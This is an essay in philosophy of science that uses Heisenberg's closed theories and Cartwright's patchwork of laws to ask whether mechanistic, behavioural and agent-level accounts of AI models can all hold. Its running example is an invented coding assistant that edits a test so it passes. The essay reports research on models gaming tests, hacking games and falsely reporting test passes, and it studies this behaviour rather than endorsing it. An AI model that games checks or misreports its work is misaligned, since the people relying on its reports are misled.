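# Whether mechanistic, behavioural and agent-level descriptions of an AI model can all be valid without reducing to one theory

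## Which three descriptions of an AI model are at issue, and what does the question ask?

Researchers describe a trained AI model in three main ways. A mechanistic description explains how the model's internal variables, such as its weights and the circuits researchers trace among them, cause its outputs. A behavioural description sets out regularities between inputs, conditions and outputs, without referring to internals or attributing goals. An agent-level description treats the outputs as actions chosen based on beliefs, preferences or goals. Philosophers of science have long asked whether several such accounts of one thing can all be valid, or whether all but one must eventually give way to a single underlying theory. Most of their examples come from physics and biology. Language models are an unusual test case because their developers can read every number inside them and still disagree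 about why a model did what it did.

### One edit, three accounts

In an invented case, a user asks a coding assistant to repair a program that calculates shipping charges. One test expects a charge of 12.40 for a parcel, but the program returns 11.90. The assistant rewrites the program four times, and the test fails each time. On the fifth turn it opens the test file, replaces 12.40 with 11.90, runs the tests again and reports that everything passes.

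The assistant is built around a language model. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes what such a model computes. Software splits the existing text into tokens ("unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness") and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of processing blocks then revises each vector based on the earlier text, and a last step converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again. The intermediate numbers are called the model's activations.

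A mechanistic account of the edit would identify the activations that led to it and show what happens when someone changes them. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, attempted this for coding tasks whose tests contradict each other, so that no honest program can pass. They had each model write short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none of them about cheating, and subtracted the average activations for the good stories from those for the bad ones. They call the resulting direction in activation space task badness. In the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, activation along this direction rose over the ten turns before the first test edit, from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the length of the activation vector, and barely changed in runs without an edit. On one task, the model cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting a moderate amount of the direction while the model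 worked reduced this to 39%, while using a random direction did not change the rate. This is decent evidence that the direction is a cause of cheating, but the amount subtracted was about ten times the natural rise, and in another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the direction marked failing runs without separating cheating from honest failure. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where activation along a "desperate" direction rose with each failed attempt and amplifying it made the model game its tests more often. In that paper's example, the model used a shortcut solution rather than editing a test.

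A behavioural description starts by counting what a model does, without referring to its activations or to what it wanted. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to conflict with the written task. A model could then pass only by violating the task, so they counted every pass as cheating. GPT-5, then a leading model, cheated on 54% of the tasks in one version drawn from real software projects, but on 9% when it was given the option to stop and flag the task for a human. On a set of smaller programming problems, changing only the wording of the prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer agents on ten kinds of task and found overall cheating rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, though in its software tasks cheating meant looking up the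 existing fix, not editing a test.

Most users would first ask what the assistant was trying to do. Perhaps it wanted the test to pass and chose the easiest way to get there. Perhaps it believed that 12.40 was a mistake and meant to correct it. The second reading is plausible, because Qwen's reasoning before an edit often described the test as containing a typo, and Phan and colleagues point out that contradictory tests can elicit repairs that the model openly discloses. We would expect the two purposes to lead to different behaviour in other cases, since an assistant trying to correct a mistake would mention the change and leave correct tests alone.

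In a preliminary report, Gerson and Aditya looked for evidence of purposes in models playing board games against a strong opponent. The models could spend points on a hint or hack the game, and the researchers varied how many points the hint required. When it required more, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro chose it less and hacked more, as one would expect of something that weighs what it gives up against what it gains. Smaller models showed no such pattern. Gerson and Aditya say outright that they have proved nothing about the models' cognition. Their caution is sensible because, as the researcher who writes as TurnTrout observes, different motivations can produce identical behaviour. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that even where an experiment finds a causal mechanism for deception, the objective behind it may have come from outside the model. None of the experimental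 designs tested in the paper could rule this out.

### The model and the deployed system

The model in the shipping case produced text containing a command, but it never touched a file itself. Other software, called the harness, carried the command out. The harness feeds the model its task, manages its context and passes on its actions. The deployed system is the model together with its prompt, sampling settings, tools, memory and surrounding software. A recital of the EU AI Act similarly treats models as components that become AI systems only when something more, such as a user interface, is added. In its guidance on the Act, the European Commission says that an AI agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose model and count as a system.

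The same model can score very differently with different harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that lets it carry forward notes it chooses, and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a threefold gain from similar settings for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

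"This model edits tests half the time" is shorthand for a claim about a deployed system, as are other behavioural findings about agents. When Zhong and colleagues hid the test files from the agents, successful cheating fell to nearly zero, even though the models were unchanged. Mechanistic findings concern the model itself, although its activations depend on input from the harness. It is less clear where an agent-level description belongs. When a user says that the assistant wanted the tests to pass, the behaviour they are describing may depend as much on a line in the prompt as on anything in the weights.

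### Marr's levels

Cognitive science already has a scheme for describing one system in several ways, though the three descriptions may not map directly onto it. In 1982 David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, proposed three levels of analysis for an information-processing system. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and the implementation level describes how these are physically realised. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the levels with a cash register. At the computational level, the register does addition. At the algorithmic level, it might take decimal numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry. At the implementation level, it may consist of gears or silicon.

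Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply the scheme to language models in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. At the computational level, they start from the training objective, predicting the next token, and reason that a model trained this way should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text. GPT-4 did. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, a number that people presumably write less often. At the algorithmic level, they infer a model's representations from its behaviour in experiments, such as its characteristic errors or similarity judgements. The implementation level covers artificial neurons, features and circuits.

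Marr's levels do not correspond one to one with the three descriptions. An account of a circuit usually covers both the steps of a procedure and the parts that carry them out, so a mechanistic description includes Marr's implementation level and much of his algorithmic level. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the boundary between these two levels. Keller and Eisenmann place the boundary elsewhere. They count the computer's logic gates as the physical substrate, which would move weights and circuits up a level.

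The agent-level description does not match any one of Marr's levels. Like a computational-level description, it refers to goals, but they need not be the same goals. Developers optimised the model for next-token prediction in its main phase of training, whereas the assistant's goal on one occasion, if it had one, was to get the shipping test to pass. In He and colleagues' example of deception, the intention to deceive appears at both the algorithmic level (how the model represents it) and the implementation level (where in the network it is). *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, equates Marr's computational level with a "behavioural level", which it describes as both the mapping from inputs to outputs and the goal of the system. This places the behavioural and agent-level descriptions at the same level.

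"Behavioural" can refer to a kind of evidence as well as a level of description. Ku and colleagues use behavioural experiments to reach conclusions about algorithms. Gerson and Aditya took rates of hacking as evidence about motives. Even the mechanistic work on task badness relied on a cheating rate to show that the direction mattered. A behavioural description states only a regularity, such as that edits become more frequent under certain conditions. It is easy to go further without noticing, because the word "cheating" already suggests a motive. Zhong and colleagues' measure mostly avoids this problem because it is a pass rate on tasks that nobody can pass honestly. Phan and colleagues label runs by whether the agent attempted to breach an expectation of honest work, often using another language model's judgement, so their labels are partly agent-level descriptions.

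### Four claims that can come apart

Someone who holds that the three descriptions are all valid and do not reduce to one theory may have any of four claims in mind:

- Closure: each description is closed.
- Irreducibility: none of them reduces to another.
- Compatibility: all three can be true of the same system at the same time.
- Necessity: the three are jointly necessary, meaning that dropping any one of them leaves some stated question about the system unanswered.

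"Closed" has two senses here. A closed theory, as the physicist Werner Heisenberg used the term, is a consistent system of concepts and laws that he held to be exact and final within its domain. A closed description need only contain enough variables to predict those same variables under stated conditions. For example, addition gives a closed description of a working cash register, because the prices determine the total without any reference to the gears.

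Suppose a behavioural description of test editing contains the wording of the prompt, the access to the tests and the number of failed attempts. The description is closed if these determine the probability of an edit. It is not closed if two runs can match on all three while a reading of the activations still helps to predict which one will end in an edit. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that the rise in task badness separated cheating from non-cheating runs moderately well. In a randomly chosen pair with one run of each kind, the cheating run shows the larger rise about 77% of the time. This only hints that the description is not closed, because the runs also differed in what the model had written by then, which a richer behavioural description could include.

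"Irreducible" is also ambiguous. A description is irreducible in principle if nobody could derive it from a lower-level one, even with unlimited knowledge and computing power. It is irreducible in explanation if it can be derived, but replacing it with the lower-level account would lose something that it explains. An engineer with the plans of a cash register can derive every total it will ever show, so addition is not irreducible in principle. Yet a mechanical register and an electronic one show the same total for the same basket, and separate accounts of gears and transistors would not explain why. Philosophers use the term "multiple realisation" for cases like this, where different lower-level arrangements produce the same higher-level property. It also occurs in neural networks. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) mentions the "clock" and the "pizza", two procedures that small networks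 can learn for the same kind of addition, as a difference that mechanistic work is suited to finding.

Supervenience is a weaker relation than reduction. It holds when nothing can differ at the higher level without some difference at the lower one. A language model's behaviour supervenes, almost by construction, on the combination of its weights, its inputs, the harness and the random choices made in sampling, because nothing else is left that could change the behaviour. The weights alone are not enough, since GPT-6 Astra's two scores came from one model. Whether beliefs and goals supervene on the same base depends on what one takes them to be. They stay close to behaviour under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts a system by treating it as a rational agent. Supervenience leaves the irreducibility claim open, because it guarantees that the higher level depends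 on the lower one but doesn't provide a way to derive one from the other.

According to He and colleagues, accounts at different levels should be consistent with one another. This is hard to dispute for correct accounts of the same system, but the accounts people actually give can conflict. Suppose that on one account the assistant edits tests only to repair them, so it will leave alone any test it recognises as correct. If on another account mounting failure pushes it towards an edit whatever it makes of the test, it will sometimes change a test it recognises as correct, so the two accounts cannot both be right. An exact derivation of one description from another would show that the two are compatible, but two descriptions can also agree without anyone being able to derive either from the other.

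A description can be necessary only relative to a question. He et al. maintain that each of Marr's levels contributes something the others do not, but they take this view from neuroscience and do not test it on a model. Testing it would require naming a question and showing that two of the descriptions, pursued thoroughly, fail to answer it. This is harder than it seems. When Fischl-Lanzoni et al. doubled the dose that had cut Qwen's cheating to 39%, the cheating stopped altogether, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that a test had passed when it had just failed. Counting only test edits would have made this look like a complete success. Comparing the model's replies with the test results revealed the failure, so a better behavioural description would have caught it without any reading of the activations.

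## What did Heisenberg mean by a closed theory?

Heisenberg worked out the first complete form of quantum mechanics in 1925 and spent much of the next fifty years considering the status of the physics it seemed to replace. In a 1935 lecture that appears in *Philosophic Problems of Nuclear Science*, he argued that modern physics restricts where the classical laws apply but leaves their validity untouched. He gave the example of Archimedes' law of the lever, which still underlies every machine for raising loads and which he had no doubt always would. Many of his colleagues concluded instead that relativity and quantum theory had refuted Newton, or had at least reduced his laws to a good approximation.

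In *The Relation of Quantum Theory to Other Parts of Natural Science*, a chapter of his 1958 book *Physics and Philosophy*, Heisenberg writes that a closed theory must have definitions and axioms that mathematics can represent without contradiction, and must cover a wide field of experience.

### Four theories and one omission

By 1958 Heisenberg thought four theories had reached their final form. Newtonian mechanics covers the motion of solid bodies and fluids, including sound. The theory of heat uses quantities such as entropy and free energy. The third combines electricity, magnetism and light with special relativity. Quantum theory covers atoms, chemistry and properties of materials such as electrical conductivity.

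Heisenberg counted the theory of heat as a separate closed theory, even though nineteenth-century physicists had already derived its laws statistically from the mechanics of large numbers of particles. He thought it unrealistic to call the theory part of mechanics. Several of its concepts have no counterpart elsewhere in physics, and the statistical version relies mainly on probability and energy. Every physical theory has a concept of energy, so physicists can combine the theory of heat with any of the others.

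The other three are more closely related. Relativity becomes Newtonian mechanics if one treats the speed of light as infinite, and so does quantum theory if one sets Planck's constant, which determines the size of quantum effects, to zero. Heisenberg expected a fifth theory, of elementary particles, that would have all three as limiting cases.

Heisenberg left out general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, because its concepts had "perhaps not yet reached" their final form, though he was sure they differed from those of the other four theories. The philosopher François-Igor Pris argues in *Werner Heisenberg's Philosophy of Physics and His Notion of a Closed Theory* that the omission was justified because the theory had too little data behind it, nobody had reconciled it with quantum theory, and nobody had convincingly detected gravitational waves. Physicists detected these waves in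 2015 but still have no agreed quantum theory of gravity.

### The marks of a closed theory

A closed theory has axiomatic form. Each concept corresponds to a mathematical symbol, and the equations fix how the concepts are connected. In a 1948 paper that Pris summarises, Heisenberg added that the axioms grow out of experience but can't be read directly from it. This separates a closed theory from a phenomenological one, which stays close to a particular set of observations. Heisenberg's example of a phenomenological theory was Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy. A phenomenological theory can be more accurate than a closed theory over a narrow range, but it adapts badly to anything new. Ptolemy's system might count as closed in the weaker, mathematical sense, since it predicts planetary positions from planetary positions, but Heisenberg did not consider it a closed theory.

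The concepts also interlock so tightly that changing one would generally destroy the whole system. If a physicist tried to repair Newton's mechanics by letting time depend on motion, velocity and acceleration would change meaning too, because Newton defines them using time. So would his law of gravity, in which gravity acts instantly across any distance, because "instantly" has a single meaning only if all observers agree on which events are simultaneous. This is why Heisenberg wrote that nobody can improve Newtonian mechanics, only replace it with something essentially different.

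His boldest claim is exactness. Wherever Newton's concepts can describe events, Heisenberg held, Newton's laws are strictly correct. Speeds near that of light show what he meant by the condition. Newton's equations contain a single time, t, which is the same for everyone. In special relativity, an observer moving at velocity v relative to another gives the same event a different time:

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

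Here x is the position of the event along the direction of motion, and c is the speed of light. At walking pace t′ and t are practically equal. At 90% of the speed of light the square root is about 0.44, so a moving clock runs at less than half the rate of one at rest, and the two observers disagree about which events happen at the same time. Heisenberg concluded that at such speeds no conceivable watch would measure the quantity t in Newton's equations, so Newton's laws can be neither right nor wrong about its value.

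An electron can fall inside the domain of classical mechanics in one experiment and outside it in another. In a cloud chamber, a container of vapour in which a passing particle leaves a visible trail, classical mechanics correctly predicts the electron's track. When an electron bounces off a diffraction grating and nobody observes its track, the concepts of position and velocity no longer clearly apply.

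But Newton's concept of time fails gradually. A clock on a GPS satellite travels at about 3.9 kilometres a second, roughly a thousandth of one per cent of the speed of light, and loses about 7 microseconds a day because of its speed. If the concept stops applying wherever relativity makes any difference, Newton's laws may be strictly correct nowhere. Heisenberg had part of an answer, which was to treat the laws as an idealisation covering only the parts of experience that their concepts can put in order. On this view, the concepts are connected exactly to one another but fit the world only loosely. This keeps the laws exact, but it makes the claim that they are strictly correct much weaker than it first appeared.

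Heisenberg considered a closed theory final because its laws are exact. If nobody can improve the laws within their domain, later discoveries can only show where that domain ends. Physicists also keep using the old concepts to report new experiments. They say that a neutron was detected at a certain place and time, even though only quantum theory explains the process behind the detection. Schiemann (2009) points out in *Werner Heisenberg's Position on a Hypothetical Conception of Science* that established theories are therefore valid only within limits. Heisenberg expected the concepts of his own day to meet limits as well.

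A closed theory is also compact, with a few axioms covering a great variety of phenomena because their equations have so many solutions. A review of *Encounters with Einstein* quotes Heisenberg asking why the correct closed theory persuades the person who first sees it long before many experiments have confirmed it. He was presumably remembering his own work on quantum mechanics in 1925. But people can feel the same certainty about theories that turn out to be wrong, so it is weak evidence that a theory is correct.

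### Dirac's open theories

Heisenberg argued about this for years with Paul Dirac, another founder of quantum theory. *Open or Closed?* (Bokulich, 2004) reconstructs the dispute. Dirac thought that every theory, however well established, is an approximation that stays open to revision. *On Heisenberg's Notion of a Closed Theory* (Pris, 2013) compares Dirac's attitude to an engineer's. Dirac saw special relativity as an improved version of classical mechanics, which Heisenberg said it could not be.

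Dirac had a good example in quantum mechanics itself. In classical mechanics, a particle's position q multiplied by its momentum p gives the same result in either order. In quantum mechanics the order matters:

qp − pq = iħ

where i is the square root of −1 and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. In 1926 Dirac said that classical theory had made only one false basic assumption, that the order makes no difference. Much of the remaining mathematical structure carried over.

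Heisenberg could reply that this one change forces many others. If q and p do not commute, a particle cannot have exact values of both at once, so it no longer has a path in Newton's sense. The history of quantum theory gives him some support. Niels Bohr's early version added new laws to classical concepts, and the result was contradictory until physicists replaced the concepts too. But Dirac's method also worked. He predicted the positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart, by extending the mathematics of quantum mechanics to include relativity. His later attempt to carry another classical formulation over into quantum mechanics led eventually to Richard Feynman's method of calculating with classical paths. Dirac was less successful when he tried to bring the ether and absolute time back into electrodynamics.

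Pris suggests that a theory starts out closed and gradually becomes open as others extend it. This plausibly describes how physicists treat a theory over time, but it doesn't settle whether Newton's laws are exact or approximate. Dirac's view accounts more easily for the satellite clocks, since we would expect an approximation to have small errors that grow with speed. Heisenberg's view better explains why nobody could reach quantum mechanics by adding corrections to Newton's laws.

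### Kuhn and realism

In 1963 Heisenberg had just read *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, in which the historian Thomas Kuhn argued that science alternates between long periods of work within a shared framework and revolutions that replace it. The two men met to compare views. According to *Heisenberg Meets Kuhn* (Bokulich, 2006), they agreed that a theory's concepts must be accepted or rejected as a whole and that theories change by revolution. They also shared the idea of incommensurability, which holds that the concepts of successive theories do not translate cleanly into one another.

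Heisenberg and Kuhn disagreed about realism, the view that successful theories describe the world as it is. Kuhn thought that scientists abandon the old framework after a revolution, and he saw no need to say that the new one is closer to the truth. Heisenberg thought that Newtonian mechanics was still true.

Bokulich calls Heisenberg a pluralistic realist because he believed that different theories truly describe different domains of reality. Many readers have understandably taken him for an instrumentalist, someone who treats theories as tools for prediction and does not ask whether they are true, since he based his quantum mechanics on observable quantities and wrote in *Physics and Philosophy* (1958) that science describes "nature as exposed to our method of questioning". But his low opinion of phenomenological theories supports Bokulich's reading. He ranked Ptolemy below Newton even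 in a range where Ptolemy predicted better, which an instrumentalist would have no reason to do, and he required a closed theory to refer to something in the external world. His wartime manuscript *Reality and Its Order* also describes reality one domain at a time, from mechanics to chemistry and beyond.

How far Heisenberg's pluralism went is less clear. In 1934 he compared science to a building whose parts are joined by many passageways, although each is "a unit complete in itself". Pris thinks Bokulich emphasises the separate parts too much and the passageways too little. He denies that Heisenberg's world is "dappled", the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's word for a world whose laws hold only in patches. Pris seems right, because Heisenberg expected a fifth theory to contain three of the present four as limiting cases. He was a pluralist about which theories are valid, but he still believed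 in an order among them.

### Is the domain circular?

Heisenberg says that Newton's laws hold wherever Newton's concepts apply. If the only sign that the concepts don't apply is that the laws give wrong answers, no evidence could count against this claim. For example, Mercury's closest point to the sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Nineteenth-century astronomers applied position, mass and force to Mercury without hesitation, and the wrong prediction was their only reason to say that the concepts did not fit. A defender of Newton could have declared Mercury outside the theory's domain, and could have explained away any other failure in the same way.

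The example of the watch is better because it offers a separate test. One can ask whether any procedure could measure Newton's t without first checking whether his laws give the right answers. But physicists learned to ask this only when relativity gave them a reason to. Heisenberg admitted that no criterion shows in advance whether a term is safe to use. Before quantum theory, anyone looking at a cloud chamber would have said that the electron had followed a path, and would have thought they were simply describing the facts. A later theory can therefore break the circle, but someone who has only the closed theory cannot work out from it where its domain ends. The philosopher Erhard Scheibe thought that philosophers still did not know what it means for a concept to be applicable, and he was grateful that Heisenberg was not afraid to share their ignorance.

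Pris's defence accepts the circle. He treats a closed theory as a rule in the sense of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, where a rule gets its content from the practice of following it and no further rule settles in advance how to apply it to every new case. On this view, Newton's laws do not become false when physicists turn to electrons, just as the rules of chess do not become false when people play draughts. Physicists discover how far the rule extends by seeing whether new applications succeed. Pris concludes that nothing can falsify an established theory, which contradicts Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory must be open to refutation.

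This is a fair account of how engineers treat Newton's mechanics today. When a bridge sways unexpectedly, they recheck the loads and the measurements, and nobody suspects the laws of motion. The account works less well for a theory that is not yet established. Newton's mechanics became established partly through predictions that could have failed, such as the return of Halley's comet, and its acceptance would not have been justified if its defenders had treated it as unfalsifiable from the start. The defence also relies largely on success in use as a substitute for truth, yet Ptolemy's astronomy was used successfully for more than a thousand years even though its Earth-centred model was false.

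### Quarks

Heisenberg trusted his own judgment of when a concept had stopped applying, and in the case of quarks his judgment was wrong. Experiments had shown that colliding particles can create new ones out of their kinetic energy. In 1958 Heisenberg took this as final proof that all particles are forms of a single substance, energy. If two colliding protons can produce further particles as heavy as themselves, it seems odd to say that those particles were inside the protons all along. In *The nature of elementary particles* (1976), he suggested that it may be meaningless to ask what such particles are made of. He also blamed wrong turns in particle theory on some physicists' hope of avoiding philosophy altogether, which he considered an illusion.

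By then the idea of quarks, particles inside the proton that carry a fraction of the electron's charge, was about twelve years old. *How Did Quarks Appear in the Theory of Elementary Particles?* (Vizgin) describes how the physicists who first worked on the idea disagreed about what they had found. Yuval Ne'eman and Haim Goldberg did not believe that particles with fractional charges were real. George Zweig thought that quarks could exist on their own, while Murray Gell-Mann thought that they exist only inside larger particles, which is closest to the modern view. Heisenberg's doubts were respectable in the 1960s, when nobody had isolated a quark and many physicists hoped to treat protons, neutrons and the many related particles as equally fundamental. But from the late 1960s physicists fired electrons at protons and found small, hard objects inside. Friedman, one of the leaders of those experiments,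 said in his lecture *Are We Really Made of Quarks?* (2000) that physicists believe we are.

Heisenberg argued that a familiar concept, that of having constituents, broke down in a new field. The same kind of argument had worked well for time and for the electron's path. In this case the concept survived with an amendment, since a proton does have constituents, although nobody can pull one out. By his own account, no test could have told him this in advance. Anyone who declares beforehand that belief is the right or wrong concept for a language model is relying on the same kind of judgement.

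### Separate phenomena and shared ones

Heisenberg's theories mostly cover different phenomena. Mechanics covers cranes and planets, electromagnetism covers radio waves, and quantum theory covers atoms, so each can be exact in its own domain without contradicting the others. The three descriptions of an AI model apply to the same events. When the hypothetical coding assistant replaced 12.40 with 11.90, the activations, the known rate of such edits and the assistant's supposed purpose were all relevant to that edit. Because descriptions of the same event can conflict, "exact within its domain" does not explain how all three could be right.

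Two of Heisenberg's examples, mechanics and the theory of heat, come closer to the case of an AI model because they can describe the same thing. A single gas has both a temperature and a vast number of moving molecules. But physicists have a worked-out derivation connecting the two theories, and nobody has a derivation connecting a language model's activations to its beliefs.

The other example is a living organism. Heisenberg thought that biology might need concepts that physics lacks, such as perception, even though an organism would still behave as a physical and chemical system whenever scientists treated it as one. He offered this only as a possibility, and he acknowledged that most biologists preferred to think that physics and chemistry would be enough once they added evolutionary history. He also repeated Bohr's suggestion that the physical and biological accounts might never conflict,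 because examining a cell's molecules completely could well kill it, so nobody would ever have a full physical account of a living cell to compare with the biological one. In a language model, however, researchers can record every activation without disturbing the computation and repeat the run as often as they like, so they can check a mechanistic account of the edit and an account of what the assistant wanted against each other on the same run.

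## Is science a patchwork, as Cartwright and later pluralists argue?

Heisenberg gave each closed theory its own domain but expected a later theory to connect most of them. Cartwright (1994), in *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws*, thinks that different systems of laws may govern different parts of nature without any systematic relation between them. She calls the opposing view, that the basic laws of physics hold everywhere, fundamentalism. If she is right, we should not assume that several good descriptions of one thing must eventually merge.

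### The solar system as a machine

The planets are an awkward example for someone who doubts universal laws, since Newton's success with them persuaded many people to believe in such laws. *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, a chapter of Cartwright's 1999 book *The Dappled World*, starts with them anyway. Johannes Kepler had found that Mars moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton explained this with two bodies and a force. The sun, of mass M, attracts a planet of mass m at a distance r with the force

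F = GMm/r²

where G is a constant. Newton showed that an elliptical orbit of this kind requires a force of this form, and that such a force can produce an elliptical orbit.

The explanation also requires that nothing else disturbs the two bodies. Cartwright calls this condition shielding and the whole arrangement a nomological machine, from the Greek word for law. Its parts have fairly stable capacities and a fairly fixed arrangement, and in a stable enough environment it behaves regularly when it runs repeatedly. Kepler's laws describe what the planetary machine does, and they become less accurate when the arrangement changes. Other planets pull Mars slightly off its ellipse. Kepler's third law, which relates the size of an orbit to the time it takes, assumes that the planet's mass is negligible. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the sun's mass, so it completes its twelve-year orbit about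 two days sooner than a very light planet would on the same path.

A fundamentalist could accept all this and say that Newton's laws, which explain Kepler's, are still universal. Cartwright replies that the law of gravitation gives the force between two masses, not a regularity in how they move, because their motion depends on everything else in the arrangement. She therefore reads the law as describing a capacity, which a body can exercise in many settings with very different results. In an example by Towfic Shomar, the repulsion between two electrons brings them closer together. It pushes one electron out of the open end of a tube, a magnetic field bends its path, and it ends up in a side chamber, nearer to the other electron than it began. Taxes also have a capacity to affect prices. They usually raise them, but in a model by the economist Harold Hotelling, a tax on one of two related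 goods can lower that good's price.

The discovery of Neptune seems to favour universal laws. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers trusted Newton's law enough to look for an unknown planet, and they found one. The physicist Richard Feynman cited this to show that a correct law can lead to further discoveries. Cartwright says that the astronomers had merely described the machine wrongly, by leaving out a body that disturbed it. This is true, but they also used the law to work out where to look for a planet nobody had identified. The same strategy failed for Mercury, where astronomers searched for a planet that does not exist. In *Introduction*, a short summary of her book, Cartwright warns against generalising from such stories, because the history of science contains both striking extensions of theories and a great many failures.

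Most nomological machines are artificial. Hospitals use very sensitive magnetic detectors to help find strokes, but only inside a small metal room that keeps out other magnetism. In optical fibres, light pulses normally spread out as they travel, until they run into one another. If the fibre suits the power and frequency of the laser, a second effect narrows the pulses just enough to cancel the spreading. When researchers first tested this in 1980, their fibres and lasers happened to match. Someone who knew only those tests might have concluded that all such fibres preserve the shape of a pulse. Cartwright asks how many other prized results depend on the conditions in which scientists obtained them. But she admits that this example also helps her opponents, because physicists explain both the stable and the spreading pulses with a single, more general theory of light and matter.

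### A banknote in the wind

In 1933 Otto Neurath, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, wrote that a behaviourist psychologist could predict the result of a conditioning experiment rather accurately, while a physicist could not predict where a thousand-dollar bill would land after the wind had swept it across St Stephen's Square. According to Newton's second law, F = ma, the total force on a body equals its mass times its acceleration. Cartwright uses the example of the bill to ask whether this law is true of everything that moves.

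Mechanics has a model for part of the situation, an unsupported object near the earth. From a height of 20 metres, gravity alone would bring the bill straight down in about two seconds. A real bill flutters for much longer and may land on the far side of the square. The usual explanation is that the wind exerts a force too, so that

ma = mg + W

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and W is the force of the wind. But suppose that the only way to find W is to film the bill, calculate ma from its motion and subtract mg. Then the equation will come out true whatever the bill does. Heisenberg's claim that Newton's laws hold wherever Newton's concepts apply faced the same difficulty.

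Hoefer, in *For Fundamentalism*, rejects Cartwright's conclusion but fairly states her objection that a fundamentalist has to take it on faith that the calculated forces really acted on the bill, and that other basic laws could in principle yield those forces. A fundamentalist might reply that the wind consists of particles, which must exert the usual forces, but Cartwright thinks this assumes what is in dispute. She would accept that the wind acts through a force if someone had a molecular model of it that assigned forces by systematic rules and correctly predicted the bill's motion.

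An expert in fluid dynamics could make more progress than Neurath's physicist by asking whether the bill is flat or folded, crisp or crumpled. Cartwright expects this to work in some cases but doubts that fluid dynamics can represent all the important causes in most cases. She also regards it as a separate discipline that only loosely overlaps with mechanics. She says aeroplanes don't count against her view because engineers build them to fit models that already work, whereas someone has to find a model that fits the bill as it is.

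Cartwright's treatment of fluid dynamics is the weakest part of her example. Textbooks derive its main equations by applying Newton's second law to small volumes of fluid, so a successful simulation of the bill would be evidence for the law. The derivation also needs an assumption about how a fluid resists changes of shape, and engineers measure the relevant quantity, viscosity, instead of calculating it from mechanics. Fluid dynamics is therefore less independent of mechanics than she suggests, though it isn't only mechanics.

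Cartwright does not think the bill refutes Newton either. She says that if no model of a theory fits a situation, the theory does not apply there, so it has not made a false prediction. The earth still attracts the bill, and this attraction contributes to its motion, but she doubts that a sum of forces accounts for the whole motion.

### The argument in steps

Cartwright's argument runs roughly as follows:

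1. The best evidence for exact laws comes from nomological machines, where scientists can represent every important influence in the terms of the theory and keep out the rest.
2. This evidence supports each law only with a condition attached, that nothing happens which the theory cannot represent.
3. Many situations, including the banknote's, do not fit the theory's models, and nobody has shown that they all could.
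4. Success inside the machines is therefore no evidence that the laws hold everywhere without the condition.
5. So we should believe that different laws hold in different domains, and that some events may fall under no law.

The first four steps give us a reason to suspend judgement about universal laws, but the fifth is a claim about what the world is like. Cartwright supports it by analogy with an argument in David Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*. Hume argues that someone already certain that a good God exists can explain all the suffering in the world, but someone who starts from the world as it appears would not infer such a God. Likewise, someone with independent assurance of universal laws could explain why the sciences look so patchy. If we have only the sciences to go on, Cartwright says, "the wiser bet is for the dappled world". The fifth step is therefore a judgement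 about how to extrapolate from the sciences, and a reasonable person could accept the first four without it.

### Realism about local knowledge

Many readers took Cartwright's 1983 book *How the Laws of Physics Lie* as an attack on realism. By 1994 she had decided that her real target was fundamentalism. She calls herself a realist about local knowledge, arguing that people could not plan, predict or set policies as they do unless some of their claims about what leads to what were objectively correct.

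Cartwright chooses everyday examples. She knows that an oak grows from an acorn and not from a pine cone. She can drop a pound coin from an upstairs window into her daughter's hands, but probably not a paper tissue. She can follow a compass north on foot, though not in her car. She can't say exactly how far such facts extend or how reliable they are, and she would revise them given new evidence. She still insists that they are knowledge and sees no reason to recast them in terms of physics before accepting them. The argument works well for claims that people act on every day. It does less to show that capacities exist, because a plan can succeed even when it relies on a false theory, provided the theory's predictions are good enough, as Ptolemy's were.

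In *The Metaphysics of the Disunified World* (1994), Cartwright argues that the existence of one world doesn't mean a single theory must eventually describe it, though realists often assume it does. Someone can believe that the world has one history and still be a pluralist about the sciences that describe it.

She also argues that a closed description may not be complete. Suppose physicists start with the properties that interest them about motion, add every property that affects motion, then every property that affects those, and continue until they can predict everything in the set from the set alone. Even if they succeed, they have not shown that the set contains every property there is. It may leave out, for example, that the banknote is green and white. By the same reasoning, finding a closed description of an AI model would not by itself show that other descriptions had nothing to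 add.

When several sets of laws apply to the same events, they also have to agree. Cartwright illustrates this with two stories about creation. In one, God writes the laws of physics, sets out the initial matter and energy, and leaves St Peter to calculate everything else. In the other, God writes down every regularity the universe will display, at every level, and St Peter has to find a starting arrangement that makes them all true together. She admits that the second job is far harder and doesn't explain how he would do it.

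### Laws that nobody can apply

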